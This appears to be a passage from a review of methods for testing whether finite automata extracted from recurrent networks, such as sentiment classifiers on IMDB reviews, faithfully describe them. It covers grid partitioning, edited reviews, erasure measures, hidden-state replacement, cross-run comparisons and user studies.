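Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, test whether a network behaves like a finite automaton by dividing its hidden states into regions on a grid. They start with two regions, one for states the network accepts and one for those it rejects. If the same symbol takes different points of a region to different regions, they split it, and they repeat this until no region needs splitting. Because the grid is finite, the process always ends. They then repeat it on finer grids. If the network behaves like a finite automaton, the number of regions should settle, and otherwise it should keep growing.

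The networks had two hidden units and learned from small sets of example strings for the seven Tomita grammars. The table gives the number of states for three of the networks.

| Network | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Grammar 2 | 341 | 881 |
| Grammar 4, after 200 rounds of training | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| Grammar 4, after 400 rounds | 4 | 4 |

Three of the seven networks still did not behave like finite automata after 10,000 rounds of training, although each had learned its examples. After 371 rounds, the network for grammar 4 classified all its training strings correctly, but the analysis produced a machine with 2,564 states. One round later, after a tiny change in the weights, a four-state machine described the network exactly. Agreement on the training strings would not have revealed this difference.

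Blair and Pollack do not expect their method to be efficient for larger networks, and a grid is infeasible for 512 hidden units. A rough substitute is to increase the number of clusters and see whether the automaton stops growing. Dong and colleagues saw growth on IMDB, as one would expect if the network isn't a small automaton. But sparse data would also produce growth, so Kolen's objection remains unresolved for review classifiers.

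### Editing the reviews

Kaushik and colleagues assembled pairs of IMDB reviews in which people changed as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. Contrast sets are similar. To test an automaton on such a pair, one runs both versions through it and the network. A faithful automaton changes its label when the network does and keeps it when the network does not, even though the correct label has changed.

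Pairs that reverse the whole verdict may be too easy a test, since almost any theory predicts that replacing all the praise with blame would change the label. Edits are more useful when the theories make different predictions about them. The table shows some such edits for an invented review, "Gorgeous photography, a witty script and a moving score, but a clumsy ending". The running total gives each opinion word one point and requires a total above zero for a positive label.

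| Version | Last opinion word decides | Running total decides |
|---|---|---|
| Original | negative | positive |
| "clumsy" becomes "lovely" | positive | positive |
| "gorgeous" becomes "ugly" | negative | negative |
| The complaint moves to the start | positive | positive |

If the last opinion word determines the label, changing "clumsy" changes the label and changing "gorgeous" doesn't. If the total determines it, the reverse is true. A few hundred such edits could distinguish the two theories even if they have the same fidelity on ordinary reviews.

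The closest published test is the adversarial-pair experiment in the 2023 paper on weighted automata, which used words' transition matrices to predict which replacements would mislead the network. Dong and colleagues also ran altered reviews through their networks to detect the alterations, but they did not check whether the automaton could predict the effect of the alterations. LISOR would need an extra step for this test because it has no rules for words that occur only in the altered reviews.

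### Erasing words

ERASER is a collection of datasets, including one of movie reviews, in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Comparing these passages, or rationales, with the words that determine an automaton's output would measure only plausibility, because the rationales show what persuaded a human reader and the network may have relied on something else.

A test of faithfulness uses the network's own output. Let p(x) be the network's probability for its label on review x, and r the words that an explanation treats as decisive. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures, which in the usual notation are

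comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If r really is decisive, the first difference should be large and the second close to zero.

These measures suit explanations that give each word a fixed importance. In an automaton, a word's effect depends on the current state. Suppose a review contains five compliments and no complaints. In a two-state automaton in which no word swaps the states, the last compliment determines the label, but erasing it changes nothing because the fourth compliment has already set the state to positive. Comprehensiveness would then be low even if the network worked exactly like the automaton.

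A better test therefore runs the automaton on the shortened review and compares its new label with the network's. A two-state automaton without swaps also yields a stronger prediction, that replacing every opinion word except the last with a neutral word should not change the label. If the network instead keeps a running total, this replacement will often change the label of a mixed review.

Erasure is also an imperfect test, because deleting words leaves a review unlike anything in the training data. If the network's output is unexpected, the cause may be the odd text rather than a fault in the explanation. Replacing the words with neutral ones reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

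### Replacing a hidden state

The most direct test is to replace the network's hidden state partway through a review with the centre of the cluster it belongs to, then run the network on the remaining words. Every automaton made from clusters implies that the differences between hidden states in the same cluster don't matter, so if the automaton is faithful, the replacement should not change the final label.

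Suppose the network's hidden state is a point on a line from −1 to 1, and the two halves of the line are the clusters. The state has reached 0.9, and the rest of the review will move it by −0.7, so it will end at 0.2 and the label will be positive. If 0.9 is replaced with the centre of the positive half, 0.5, the state will end at −0.2 and the label will be negative. If hidden states were spread evenly over the positive half, the replacement would change the label in 30% of cases where the rest of the review moves the state by −0.7. The two clusters would fail this test, even though each hidden state was in the correct half.

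One can also replace the network's state with the centre of the other cluster. In an automaton without swaps, this should reverse the label only if no setting word follows. Replacements early in the review are the most informative because they test many transitions. A replacement after the last word tests only whether the cluster has the right label, which is all that the fidelity of Dong and colleagues' five-state automaton measures.

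The test requires some care:

- The replacement has to cover everything the network carries forward, including the cell state of an LSTM and the hidden states of all its layers. Otherwise the network can recover what the cluster omits.
- A cluster's centre may be a hidden state that the network never produces. Using the hidden state from another review in the same cluster avoids this.
- A random change of the same size shows how sensitive the network is to any disturbance.
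- The result depends on the number of clusters. With one cluster per hidden state, every automaton would pass.

Weiss and colleagues ran a version of this test when they searched for counterexamples. They added the same ending to two texts from the same region and compared the network's labels, but only for formal languages. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did a similar intervention on reviews, removing two directions from a GRU's hidden state. The same method could test an automaton's states.

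State-regularized networks would also need the test, unless they meet the conditions under which they are exactly automata. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a model's "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone verifies it.

### Comparing training runs

The word lists of Hou and Zhou's MGU automata overlap very little from one training run to the next. Automata 2 and 3 share 13 negative words out of about 120 listed for the change to negative. "Worst" and "bad" are listed only for automaton 3.

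The five networks may really treat these words differently, so the small overlap does not prove that the lists are unfaithful. One can test this by repeating the extraction on the same network with different starting centres for k-means or a different sample of reviews. If the word lists change as much as they do between networks, the extraction method is the likely cause of the small overlap.

The next step is to compare each automaton with all five networks, which gives 25 fidelity scores. If the automata describe their own networks, the five scores for matching pairs should be clearly higher than the other 20. If all the scores are similar, the automata describe what the networks have in common, which may be little more than the sentiment of English words. Hou and Zhou could have made this comparison but report only the average for matching pairs.

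### Does helping people count?

*DeepSeer* was one attempt to make a network's state diagram useful for debugging. A natural test of such a tool is whether people find more errors with it than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg explain why passing this test would not show that the diagram is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

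A study could give some participants a diagram extracted from the network and others a diagram fitted only to the reviewers' labels, using the same interface for both. If both groups predicted the network's mistakes equally well, the diagram's benefit would not depend on extraction. A similar comparison applies to developers who use an automaton to repair a network. Retraining on reviews chosen because a rule looked wrong should improve the network more than retraining on the same number of reviews chosen at random or by a word list.
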